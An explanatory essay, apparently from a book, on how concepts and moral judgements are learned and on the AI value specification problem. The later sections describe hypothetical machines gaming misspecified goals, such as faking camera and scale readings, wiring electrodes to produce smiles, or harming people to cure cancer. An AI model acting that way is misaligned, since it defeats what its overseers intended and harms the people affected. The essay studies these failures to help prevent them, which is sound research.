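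Suppose a typical cup is 8 centimetres wide and 8 high, and a typical bowl is 16 wide and 6 high. A dish 11 wide and 4 high is √(3² + 4²) = 5 from the cup and √(5² + 2²) ≈ 5.4 from the bowl, so it narrowly counts as a cup. The points equally far from both prototypes form a straight line, and everything on the cup's side of it counts as a cup. This region is convex, because any dish between two cups is also a cup. Borderline cases lie near the line. A change of context can stretch one of the dimensions. For someone filling a low shelf who cares twice as much about height, the distances become 8.5 and 6.4, and the same dish counts as a bowl.

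Convexity makes learning easier. A child who has seen a few cups can average them to get a prototype, which determines the whole region. But whether a concept is convex depends on the choice of dimensions. If one dimension is how quiet a person is and the other is how solemn the occasion is, respectful behaviour lies in two opposite corners with disrespectful behaviour between them. On a dimension such as how well the behaviour suits the occasion, the respectful cases lie together. The hidden units in the funeral example in effect construct that dimension, whereas Gärdenfors has to find his dimensions before he can draw any regions.

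The philosopher Martin Peterson applied this method to ethics. In a 2017 book, he treated five principles for judging technology, including fairness and precaution, as regions around paradigm cases, so that a new case falls under the principle whose paradigm it most resembles. He and Gärdenfors later proposed measuring a machine's alignment with human values by the distance between its regions and people's. Suppose people rate unfair treatment from 0 to 10 on how unequal the outcome is and on how little say the victim had, and their typical case is at (8, 7). If one machine's typical case is at (5, 3) and a second machine's is at (7, 7), the first is 5 units from people's and the second is 1 unit away, so the second machine matches people better.

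A distance like this measures how closely the machine's classifications of unfairness match people's, but not whether the machine avoids acting unfairly. It also requires a single human region to measure from. If half the population has its typical case at (9, 2) and the other half at (1, 8), the average is (5, 5), and a machine with its typical case there matches neither half.

Building the space is laborious too, since 100 cases form 4,950 pairs for people to compare. *Cheaper Spaces* tests ready-made word embeddings as a substitute for these comparisons and finds that some approximate human similarity judgments quickly and at low cost. Such embeddings are useful for mapping ordinary concepts but riskier for measuring alignment, because a machine-made space may already contain the mismatch the researcher wants to detect.

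### Can a network think systematically?

Similarity explains little about how concepts combine. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this makes networks the wrong design for a mind. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system of symbols explains why, because both thoughts combine the same parts by the same rule. A network, by contrast, could have a unit for the first thought and nothing for the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be built to represent both, but objected that nothing in the design guarantees this unless the network implements a symbol system. The argument matters for value concepts because a machine that recognises when a guard humiliates a prisoner, but not when a prisoner humiliates a guard, has only a limited concept of humiliation.

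Paul Smolensky replied that a network can keep track of who does what without storing separate symbols. His method represents each person and each role as a list of numbers. It puts a person in a role by multiplying every number in the person's list by every number in the role's list, which gives a small grid. It then adds up the grids to represent the whole sentence. Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the lover's role (0.6, 0.8) and the beloved's role (0.8, −0.6).

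| Pattern | Top row of grid | Bottom row of grid |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| Mary as beloved | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| "John loves Mary" (the sum) | 3.0, −1.0 | 2.0, 1.0 |
| "Mary loves John" | 2.6, 1.8 | 2.2, −0.4 |

To find the lover in "John loves Mary", one multiplies the numbers in each row by the matching numbers in the lover's role and adds the products. The top row gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which represents John. The same procedure works for the other sentence, although its grid is different.

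Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that John's numbers appear nowhere in the finished grid, so they can't have the causal effects that a symbol has. They also repeated that nothing requires a network to use Smolensky's scheme. Their second point is harder to answer, because a designer adds the scheme, and a network without it may still fail. Lake and Baroni (2023) write in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that most replies have either proposed more sophisticated architectures, as Smolensky did, or denied that people are as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed.

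Lake and Baroni tried changing the training instead. They first measured how systematic people are, using an invented language in which words stand for coloured circles. For example, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" triples the circle before it, so "dax fep" means three red circles. Other words alternate the circles around them or reverse their order. The analysis covers 25 people who studied 14 examples and then worked out ten new instructions. They gave the exact answer the rules require 80.7 percent of the time. Many of their errors had a pattern, such as giving one circle for each word, as if "fep" were another colour.

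The network was a small transformer, the general type behind today's language models. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 puzzles. Each puzzle had its own randomly generated rules, so the network had to use that puzzle's examples to answer new instructions and could not rely on memorised word meanings. They then fixed its weights and gave it the task that people had done, with rules it had not trained on. The best of ten training runs got every item right when the network gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probability, it was right 82.4 percent of the time, close to the human figure.

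The comparison that bears most directly on architecture comes from two standard tests. SCAN turns commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions, and COGS turns sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni trained transformers for these tests in the usual way and in their own way, and report the following error rates:

| Test | Usual training | Lake and Baroni's training |
|---|---|---|
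| Combining "jump" with other words after one example of it alone (SCAN) | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| New combinations with "around right" (SCAN) | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| New combinations with "opposite right" (SCAN) | 100% | 0.06% |
| Mostly new nouns and verbs (COGS) | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The networks in both columns had nearly the same design, apart from a change in how the second handled its study examples, so training accounts for most of the difference. The specially trained network still got everything wrong when SCAN required longer outputs than in training, or when COGS used new and more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new puzzle resembles the training puzzles as a whole, even if the particular items are new. They had also mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them, so the network's own human-like mistakes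 are less impressive than they look.

Supporters of Fodor and Pylyshyn can cite the first column as evidence. If almost the same network fails completely after one kind of training and succeeds after another, its architecture doesn't guarantee systematic thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why minds in general think systematically, and one trained success doesn't explain that. Lake and Baroni can reply that people may not have the guarantee either, since children are not born able to combine concepts as adults do and may improve through practice. For someone building a machine, how far the ability extends beyond the training examples matters more than whether it is guaranteed, and here it did not extend to longer commands.

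### Moral knowledge without rules

The philosopher Paul Churchland applied the idea of learned prototypes to ethics. His *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (1998) uses network models of the brain to give an account of moral knowledge, and then to assess the virtue ethics tradition that began with Aristotle. On his view, a child who meets many examples of cheating, sharing and cruelty gradually forms a prototype of each. The child recognises a new act as cheating without consulting a rule, because the act produces brain activity close to the prototype for cheating.

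Churchland's later paper *Rules* gives three reasons to doubt that moral knowledge consists of rules. Social animals know what behaviour their group accepts but have no language for stating rules. Skilled pianists and chess players can't write down instructions that would make someone else equally skilled. And no creature could search all its rules for the relevant ones and apply them quickly enough to act. The last reason resembles the trouble Reiter and McCarthy had with exceptions. None of the three shows that rules have no role, since people also draft laws, argue about precedents and tell their children not to lie.

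The philosopher Andy Clark agreed with Churchland about networks but thought Churchland undervalued rules. Clark gives the example of Muslim parents who want their daughter excused from school activities that bring her physically close to boys, while the head teacher wants the girl to decide. Clark thinks each side has to state its principles before they can work out a solution. Tsu (2020) replies in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* that the parents might explain themselves with a parable from scripture instead. Either way, the two sides need something they can put into words, which a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons does not give them.

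Churchland's theory also does not establish whether the learned prototypes are good ones. A child who grows up among slave owners will learn their prototypes of theft and obedience by the same process. Ward's *Defending Ethical Naturalism* therefore separates Churchland's explanation of how people come to hold their ethical beliefs from his explanation of why some values are better than others. The same distinction applies to a trained network, which can match its examples perfectly even if the people who labelled them judged badly.

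### Is there a pattern to learn?

All of this assumes that cruel acts, or wrong acts, have something in common that a network could learn. In 1981, the philosopher John McDowell suggested that they may not. He accepted that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect. But he argued that an outsider could have a long list of the acts a moral word applies to, described in non-moral terms, and still find nothing in those descriptions that only these acts share. The outsider would then be unable to extend the list to new cases. Simon Blackburn called this idea "shapelessness".

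Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, the view that morality doesn't depend on general principles, argued that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. The pleasure an act gives someone usually counts in its favour, for example, but a torturer's pleasure makes his act worse. Tsu shows how many exceptions a rule needs when philosophers try to write such changes into it. Keeping a promise counts in favour of an act unless someone forced you to make the promise, but it still counts if they did so to stop you from harming an innocent person. Further exceptions cover promises to kill a friend's enemy, promises that the other person has asked you not to keep, and foolish promises to yourself.

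A network with a hidden layer can handle features that change direction, such as the one in the funeral example. A single unit corresponds roughly to the older view of W. D. Ross, who listed seven kinds of morally relevant feature, each of which always counts in the same direction. Dancy's examples are a reason to prefer the network with a hidden layer, which can give a feature a different effect depending on the other features present. Shapelessness would be a much more serious problem, because even this network would have no pattern to learn.

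Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They point out that descriptive information guides moral judgment. Someone who learns that an act broke a promise may judge it wrong, change her mind on learning that it saved a life, and change it back on learning that many more people died as a result. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) sets out their argument from learning. People have finite minds and meet a finite number of examples, yet after enough examples they can apply "wrong" or "game" to new cases. According to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, this is possible only if the cases share a pattern that people pick up. The pattern may be disjunctive, meaning that every case has at least one of several features, and it may be extremely complicated.

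Tsu collects several objections to this argument. Jay Garfield objected in 2000 that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and nobody has stated one even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that people may grasp a pattern without being able to state it, but Tsu thinks they then have to explain how. Neural networks, which Churchland used as evidence against rules, give his opponents at least one explanation, because backpropagation can fit thousands of weights to a pattern that nobody could write on a page.

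Dancy cited Rosch's experiments to argue that people learn the features of typical members, which other members may lack. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answered that being close enough to a prototype is itself a pattern. Tsu objected that a list of alternative features can't explain why one member is more typical than another when both have a feature from the list. This criticism is fair for a plain list but not for a weighted one. In the cruelty example, all the acts classified as cruel share a total above 0, and the size of the total gives the degree.

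McDowell's own explanation of moral learning is harder to accommodate. He thinks people can apply a moral concept to new cases because they share a way of life, including a sense of what is outrageous and what counts as a rebuke. Tsu illustrates this with a Chinese example of filial piety, in which a grown man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his elderly parents. An outsider could notice everything that several such dances have in common and still not know why anyone calls them pious. He would therefore struggle to recognise the next pious act, which might not involve dancing.

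There is little evidence for shapelessness, though philosophers have drawn large conclusions from it. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks the description in a word like "cruel" can't be separated from the evaluation is committed to shapelessness, and with it to particularism. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and the strongest claim he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that it may be true for all we know. A pattern can be too complex for people to express without being shapeless. Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness would not be unique to value words. Cases of pain, for example, may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without psychological terms. He thinks this would have no significant consequences of its own for the philosophy of mind, because it is compatible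 with theories such as functionalism, which identifies a mental state by the role it plays.

How much a machine could learn from examples of moral verdicts depends on how far the verdicts follow a pattern. Suppose each act is described by 20 yes-or-no features, which allows 1,048,576 different descriptions. If the verdicts follow no pattern, a learner must be told each one separately. A thousand labelled examples would cover less than 0.1% of the descriptions, and the learner could only guess at the rest. If the verdicts follow a weighted sum of the features, the learner has only 21 numbers to estimate, and a thousand examples may be plenty. Most interesting concepts probably lie between these extremes. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are therefore right that learning to judge new cases requires a pattern, although it need not be short or easy to state.

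Freiesleben describes a well-known theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, provided that the layer is large enough. If moral verdicts depend on the non-moral facts, as even McDowell accepts, then some function maps those facts to the verdicts, and a large network might be able to represent it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right function from a limited set of examples.

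The pattern must also be present in the information the learner receives. McDowell's outsider sees only movements and costumes. He would have more evidence if he could also hear how the parents and neighbours talked about the dance, and what else they praised and condemned. McDowell's argument is thus a warning about training data at least as much as about architecture. A network that fails to learn "cruel" from purely physical descriptions of acts might succeed, with the same design, if the descriptions also included people's reactions.

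### Guarini's network

Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people learn to judge moral cases without principles. In 2006, the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion by training a network to classify cases as acceptable or unacceptable. Each case was a short statement that one person killed another or allowed another to die, along with a motive or consequence, such as self-defence or saving other lives.

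Guarini classified moral cases with a simple recurrent network, which processes a description one piece at a time. After each piece, the network feeds a copy of its hidden units' activity back in along with the next piece. In a description of a killing in self-defence, for example, the hidden units still retain some information about who killed whom when the network reaches "in self-defence". The order of the pieces can therefore affect the verdict. Guarini tested the network on cases it had not been trained on, and concluded that some non-trivial moral classification is possible without using explicit principles.

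This partly supports Dancy's view. But people also revise their judgments, and Guarini thought that principles explain this better. One way to revise a judgment is to compare two cases that differ in a single respect. Suppose someone thinks it acceptable to let a patient die at the patient's request but unacceptable to give a lethal injection at the same request. She can ask whether the difference between killing and letting die justifies the different verdicts, and change one of them if it doesn't. To do this, she has to identify the difference and consider how much it matters in general. The network could not do this, and its verdicts changed only when Guarini changed the training.

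Guarini's later paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses more networks of this type to question whether such networks support Dancy. It focuses on principles that are short enough for people to survey and that state only what counts for or against an act, such as "killing counts against an act". People compare cases along many dimensions at once, and these principles are attempts to put those dimensions into words. Guarini found that such principles helped to explain how one of his networks arranged its cases. A network without stored rules can therefore still behave in ways that rules partly describe.

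The experiment is a weak test of shapelessness, because the descriptions given to the network as input already contained much of the moral judgement. Whoever describes an act as "self-defence" has already decided who attacked whom and whether the response was defensive, and people often argue about those questions in court.

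## The argument that human values are too complex to write down, 2007 to 2017

Guarini's network only had to classify cases that a person had already described. A machine that chooses its own plans also has to rank outcomes that nobody thought to describe. The value specification problem is how to give such a machine a function that ranks outcomes as people would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued from 2007 that nobody could write that function by hand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded, later based part of its research programme on this argument.

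### The burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner sets a reset probability for each outcome. If these are 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to land tails as heads. The device has no mind and does not take instructions in English, but it has scanners and can match patterns.

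The owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his mother trapped inside. He scans a photograph of her and sets the device to make resets less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly moving it away from the centre. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. The device also has a regret button, and it makes outcomes in which someone presses the button extremely unlikely. A burning beam crushes the owner before he can reach the button.

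The request sounds safe because a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building. The owner wanted his mother alive, unhurt and not terrified. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky also asks harder questions, such as whether a convicted murderer's death would be acceptable, or whether a frozen head is a person. Each patch to the request adds one more of these judgments, much as each repair to a default rule in the earlier logics added one more exception. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

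The risk of disaster also depends on how strongly the device favours some outcomes over others. If, without the device, the mother had a 1 in 10 chance of being rescued by firefighters and a 1 in a million chance of being thrown clear by an explosion, rescue would be 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the owner then set the reset probability at 99% for a rescue and 1% for an explosion, rescue would still be about 1,000 times as likely. The explosion would become more likely only if his settings favoured it by more than 100,000 to 1. A bad description of the goal is therefore much more dangerous in a device that maximises distance than in one that slightly improves the odds.

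### Is value complex?

Yudkowsky's argument contains two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that human values have high algorithmic complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that ranks outcomes as people do would be long. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the full list.

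The main evidence for the first claim is that people value many things that don't seem to reduce to one another. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, achievement, adventure and a good reputation. These don't seem to matter only because they make people happy. A machine designed only to make people happy would stop giving them freedom once it found an easier way, such as a drug, and most people would regard that as a loss. Some utilitarians would not, and they can consistently deny that value is complex by holding that everything on the list matters only as a source of happiness. They would still have to write a program that identifies happiness, and past attempts to define even "knowledge" are discouraging.

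A more abstract argument is that most long strings of digits have no short description, so any proposed short formula for human values is probably wrong. This is weak evidence, because evolution, upbringing and argument produced human values, and those processes could have left a good deal of regularity that random digits lack.

Yudkowsky accepts that human values, though complex, have a finite description that would cover every judgment a person would make. The human genome contains less than 800 megabytes of information, which limits the complexity of the values we inherit, though not of those we learn from other people. A machine could store a description of that size, even though a programmer could not feasibly type it. The complexity claim is therefore a much stronger argument against writing values by hand than against learning them.

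Complexity also depends on what the machine already contains. "Do what my mother would approve of" is a short instruction if the machine has an accurate model of the mother, but a very long one if it has only scanners. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that one could safely tell a genie that shares one's values to do "what I should wish for". In a note added in May 2024, he emphasised that his essay concerns how much information a machine's goals must contain, and was never meant to show that a very intelligent machine could not understand or predict human values.

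### Is value fragile?

In January 2009, Yudkowsky added the claim that value is fragile: a machine with nearly all human values could still produce a future worth almost nothing. In his best-known example, a powerful machine with every human value except boredom, which makes people want variety, might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. A machine whose values left out consciousness might fill the universe with discoveries and achievements that nobody was there to enjoy. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose loss would do the most damage.

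Complexity and fragility are separate properties. A photograph contains millions of numbers, but one wrong pixel hardly matters, while a four-digit PIN is useless if one digit is wrong. Even if a list of human values were very long, its length would not show that a machine must get every item right.

The harm from omitting a value depends on how the values combine. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of effort among ten goods, and each good contributes the square root of the effort spent on it. If the contributions add, the best plan spends 10 on each good, for a total of 31.6. A machine that omits one good spends 11.1 on each of the other nine and achieves 30, a loss of about 5%. If the contributions multiply, omitting one good makes the whole product zero. Consciousness plausibly multiplies, because pleasure, friendship and discovery all seem to lose most of their worth if nobody experiences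 them. Reputation seems more likely to add, because a future in which nobody cared about it would lack something but would hardly be worthless.

Critics objected particularly to the example of boredom, arguing that any machine with goals has to explore and so will develop something like boredom without anyone building it in. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection. A machine that explores only to find the best option has a reason to stop once further search is no longer worthwhile, and can then repeat that option indefinitely. People, by contrast, often want something new even when they know they liked the old thing better.

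*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* accepts that human values are complex but argues that a machine with all of them might still create a simple future. A uniform future would therefore not prove that the machine lacked some of our values. This makes it harder to judge from imagined futures whether value is fragile, meaning that leaving out part of it would usually be disastrous. Imagined futures are the only evidence offered for fragility, and they show that a few omissions could be disastrous but not that most would be.

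### From writing values to learning them

In a 2011 paper, Yudkowsky concluded that a machine should learn human values in detail from people and then refine them. MIRI made learning values one of its main research problems. Its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a programme with six supporting papers, one of them on learning values.

In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein imagine a machine that cures cancer by stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robot laboratories and kidnapping people to experiment on. Its operators meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but what counts as bad depends on culture and on shared knowledge that people rarely state. Soares and Fallenstein therefore call the operators' intentions "a complex, vague, fuzzy, context-dependent notion". They think it implausible that anyone could write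 those intentions out in full, even for a simple task. Programs learn from examples to identify cats in pictures, although nobody can write a rule for doing so, and Soares and Fallenstein propose that machines should learn values in a similar way.

If a machine is to learn values from examples, people must decide what the examples should describe. Suppose they want a machine to put a sandwich in a room, and they label the readings of a camera and a scale as good whenever a sandwich is there. The machine could produce the same readings by putting a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. People could instead label objects in the machine's model of the world. But that model may change as the machine learns, and the label "person" may no longer clearly apply to anything once the machine starts to represent people as collections of cells.

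Soares and Fallenstein also warn that the simplest rule that fits a set of examples may be the wrong one. People might label many scenes of happy humans as good and many scenes of needless suffering as bad. A machine could learn that anything human-shaped with a happy expression is good, and build large numbers of smiling mechanical dolls. Producing a set of examples that rules out every such mistake would be about as hard as writing a definition.

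An alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers which goals would make it sensible. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues object that the method assumes people pursue their goals competently, so someone who smokes while trying to give up would appear to value smoking.

### What happens when a machine maximises a learned concept

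Suppose a single unit learns to recognise happy people from their smiles per hour and the hours they spend in company each day. Nobody in the training data smiles more than 20 times an hour or has more than 6 hours of company a day. The trained unit starts at −4, adds 0.3 for each smile and 0.5 for each hour of company, then uses the usual S-shaped function to convert the total into a score between 0 and 1.

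| Case | Smiles per hour | Hours of company | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy person in the training data | 3 | 1 | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| Happy person in the training data | 15 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Highest values in the training data | 20 | 6 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Person alone, with electrodes on the face | 600 | 0 | 176 | Almost exactly 1 |

The unit may classify every ordinary person correctly, including people who weren't in its training data. But a machine that uses the same unit to choose plans will still rank the electrodes above any ordinary life. In the training data, people smiled because they were happy, so no example showed how to classify a smile that electrodes produce without happiness.

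The machine will also sacrifice company if smiles are cheaper. If an hour of company costs £10 and an extra 100 electrically induced smiles an hour cost £1, a pound adds 0.05 to the total when spent on company and 30 when spent on electrodes, so the machine spends nothing on company. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described an even worse case in 2014, in which the objective leaves out something people care about, such as sleep. A machine will often push the omitted thing to an extreme value for a small gain elsewhere.

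Prototypes do not solve the problem by themselves. The nearest-prototype rule that Gärdenfors used classifies the person with electrodes as happy, because that person is about 585 units from the typical happy person at (15, 4) and 597 from the typical unhappy one at (3, 1). A machine that looked for the clearest member of the category might choose the electrodes, but one that looked for people close to the happy prototype never would, because 585 is an enormous distance. The difference between typicality and membership that psychologists found in the 1970s therefore matters a great deal once a machine acts on a concept.

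One remedy is to make the machine optimize less aggressively. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a "quantilizer", which ranks a range of ordinary actions by how well they should work and picks at random from the top 1%. Any particular action becomes at most 100 times as likely as before. If one in a million ordinary plans for cheering someone up involved electrodes, the machine would choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. Taylor and colleagues admit that a suitable range of actions is hard to find. Picking from the top 1% may work quite well for cheering someone up, but even the top 1% of ordinary attempts to cure cancer would probably all fail.

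### Conservative concepts

Another remedy is to narrow the concept. Yudkowsky's example was a burrito-making machine that has been shown good burritos and various things that are not burritos. The simplest rule that separates them might be "a tortilla wrapped around a filling", but a poisoned burrito also fits that rule, because the bad examples didn't include one. A conservative concept would cover as little as possible beyond the good examples, and the machine would make only burritos that fell well inside it.

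Taylor and colleagues use screwdrivers to explain why a concept's boundary cannot simply include "as little as possible". A machine that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and uses the simplest boundary may make extremely small ones because they are cheap. If it uses the narrowest boundary, only those 10,000 objects count as screwdrivers, and it can't copy any of them precisely enough to make another. The right boundary lies somewhere between these extremes, but they do not claim to know how to define it, or whether a natural definition exists.

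More detailed measurements make the choice harder. Suppose a machine accepts a burrito only if every measurement falls within the range of the good examples, and each measurement of a good new burrito has an independent 1% chance of falling outside that range. With two measurements, the machine rejects about 2% of good burritos. With 100 it rejects 63%, and with 1,000 it rejects nearly all of them. The machine could ignore measurements that don't matter, such as the exact shade of the tortilla, but it would first need a way to identify them. If it ignored the measurement that detects poison, it could accept a poisoned burrito.

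A conservative concept also favours whatever its examples have in common, including their injustices. This is rarely a problem with burritos, because customers usually want one that closely resembles past burritos. But a conservative concept of a fair trial, learned from English trials of 1850, would exclude juries with women on them, because no women sat on the juries in those trials.

### Asking about ambiguous cases

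A machine could also ask a person when its examples leave the answer open. In the smile example, a second rule that starts at −5, adds 2 for each hour of company and ignores smiles would also classify the happy and unhappy people in the table correctly. For the person with electrodes, however, the first rule gives almost 1 and the second gives 0.007. A machine that kept both rules would detect the disagreement and could ask before it acted.

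MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* illustrates the same idea with four positive and four negative points on a plane. Several boundaries separate the two groups but classify a new point differently, so the program requests the point's label and discards the boundaries that were wrong. The formal version is called "Knows What It Knows" learning. For each new case, the program must either give an answer or output "I don't know", in which case a person supplies the label. The program fails if any answer is off by more than a set margin. The aim is to avoid failing without requesting too many labels.

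With 100 candidate rules that each give a definite yes or no, the program needs at most 99 questions, because each disagreement it asks about eliminates at least one rule. This works only if one of the 100 is correct. If they all omit the same consideration, they will agree on a wrong answer and the program will not ask. Allowing every possible rule avoids this problem, but then the program has to ask about every possible case, because it has ruled out no pattern in advance. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient methods existed only for simple sets of rules, which did not include large neural networks.

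A well-known parable illustrates the danger that a system will learn the wrong feature from its training data. In it, an army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but the photographs of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to detect brightness. The researcher Tom Dietterich described a similar case in his own laboratory. Slides of different insects had been made on different days, and a program identified the insects with remarkable accuracy from the size of the air bubbles, which varied by day.

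Only some gaps are worth asking people about. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* points out that people care whether the human-shaped objects in a scene are really human, but usually don't care whether there is a breeze. A machine must already know something about what people value to tell which gaps matter. Otherwise, it will either bother people constantly or miss an important gap.

If a system queries its operator about whether a frozen head is a person, the operator may be unsure, answer differently next month, or disagree with a colleague. More labels can fill gaps in the training data, but they cannot clarify a borderline case or settle a dispute about what a concept should cover.

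### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked with MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted machines to extend their concepts into new situations instead of staying close to old ones. In 2020, he described how a concept can "splinter" when a machine's model of the world changes. Features that had always occurred together now occur separately, and the old concept doesn't determine which of them counts. He later called the task of extending the concept correctly "concept extrapolation".

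A test from Aligned AI, a company he co-founded, shows the method on a small scale. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it, and every unsmiling face has the word "SAD". The program also receives unlabelled pictures in which the faces and words do not match. It looks for rules that fit the labelled pictures but disagree about the mixed ones, and should find one that depends on the face and another that depends on the word. A person then needs to label only one mixed picture to show which rule she meant. The program can apply that rule to other mixed pictures, whereas a conservative program would leave them unclassified.

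The method works well when there are only a few plausible ways to extend the concept. Suppose ten features always occur together in the labelled data, so that every example has either all of them or none. If the program can assume that just one feature matters, four well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. But ten features can combine in 1,024 ways, and the labels cover only two of them. If any combination of features might matter, a person may have to judge the other 1,022. The program also needs unlabelled examples in which some of the features occur without the others, and there may be none for a future unlike anything in the past.

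The problem is harder if a splintered concept has no correct extension for the machine to find. People used "dead" for the end of breathing, heartbeat and brain activity together until doctors became able to keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working. Doctors and legislators then had to decide which of these would count as death, and they did not all make the same choice. A machine could list the options, but it could not work out from the older uses of the word which one people would choose.

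### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, thought that the stories about disastrous wishes depended on a bad theory of concepts. He made the argument in a 2012 essay and developed it in papers and discussions up to 2015. His main target was the scenario in which a machine told to make people happy forces everyone onto a dopamine drip. The machine is supposed to be intelligent enough to overpower humanity, yet it accepts an interpretation of "happy" that conflicts with nearly everything people have said about happiness, including their objections to the drip. Loosemore argued that a machine that ignored so much contrary evidence would make similar mistakes about everything else and would be too incompetent to be dangerous.

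He blamed the assumption that a machine stores its goal as a single logical statement and treats whatever it deduces from that statement as beyond question. He proposed a design in which a concept consists of a very large number of weak constraints that act at once. The system settles on the interpretation that satisfies most of them, as people seem to do when they understand a sentence. The idea comes from the neural network research of the 1980s.

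This design answers part of the fragility argument because losing one of many constraints does the concept little harm, whereas losing one clause can ruin a definition. As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 constraints bear on happiness, and each adds 0.01 if satisfied and subtracts 0.01 if not. An ordinary happy life satisfies 800 and scores +6, while the compulsory drip satisfies 150 and scores −7. If the designers got 20 constraints backwards, neither score would change by more than 0.4.

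The usual reply is that a machine may know exactly what its makers meant by "happy" and still act on the quantity they programmed it to increase. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, summed this up in the title of a September 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* compares this with contraception. People kept using contraceptives after learning that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction. Bensinger added that the makers have to set the machine's first goals before it is clever enough to understand them, and by the time it could explain their mistake, it may have no wish to correct it.

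Bensinger's reply is right about a machine with two separate parts, one that models the world and one that ranks plans. If the second part counts dopamine molecules, a better understanding of happiness in the first part only helps the machine predict how people will resist. Like the anthropologist studying blasphemy, the machine understands a value that it does not share. Loosemore answered that he had proposed a different kind of machine, in which the constraints that fix the meaning of "happy" also drive the choice of action. Bensinger's reply does not refute that design, but it does show that understanding a value is not enough to make a machine act on it, so someone has to build that connection.

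Even with that connection, a concept made of weak constraints may fail under a determined search for inputs that break it. MIRI recounts that in 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy very slightly changed a picture that a neural network had correctly classified as a panda, and the network then classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. They explained that many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a picture consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and each has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in the score for "gibbon". Moving every number by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score is too small a change to see, but it adds 10.5 to the weighted total, enough to lift the score from 0.007 to 0.996.

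Many weak cues therefore protect a concept against scattered mistakes, which tend to cancel, but not against a search that pushes all the cues in the same direction. The constraints in Loosemore's design would interact rather than just add up, so the design might have resisted such a search better than the panda network did. Nobody could test this in 2015, because no program understood "make people happy" well enough.

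## How language models came to fit a word's meaning to its context, from 2013

To act on an instruction such as "make people happy", a program needs some representation of what the words mean in that sentence. Cyc's staff had tried to write such meanings by hand. From 2013, researchers made faster progress by training networks on ordinary, unlabelled text. The first of these networks learned one fixed meaning for each word. Later ones adjust a word's meaning to the words around it, which is much closer to how people use words like "good" and "fair".

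### One vector for each word

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced Word2vec, a small neural network that learns an embedding for each word from the words that appear near it. It builds on an idea linguists proposed in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. For example, someone who has never seen the word "halberd" can guess that it is a bladed weapon from sentences in which soldiers carry, sharpen and swing one.

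*Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) describes how a network learns word vectors. The network predicts a missing word in a sentence from the remaining words. It repeats this over a large collection of text, while backpropagation adjusts its weights. After training, the weights that connect a word to the hidden layer serve as that word's vector. "Knife" and "scissors" get similar vectors because both help to predict words like "sharp" and "cut".

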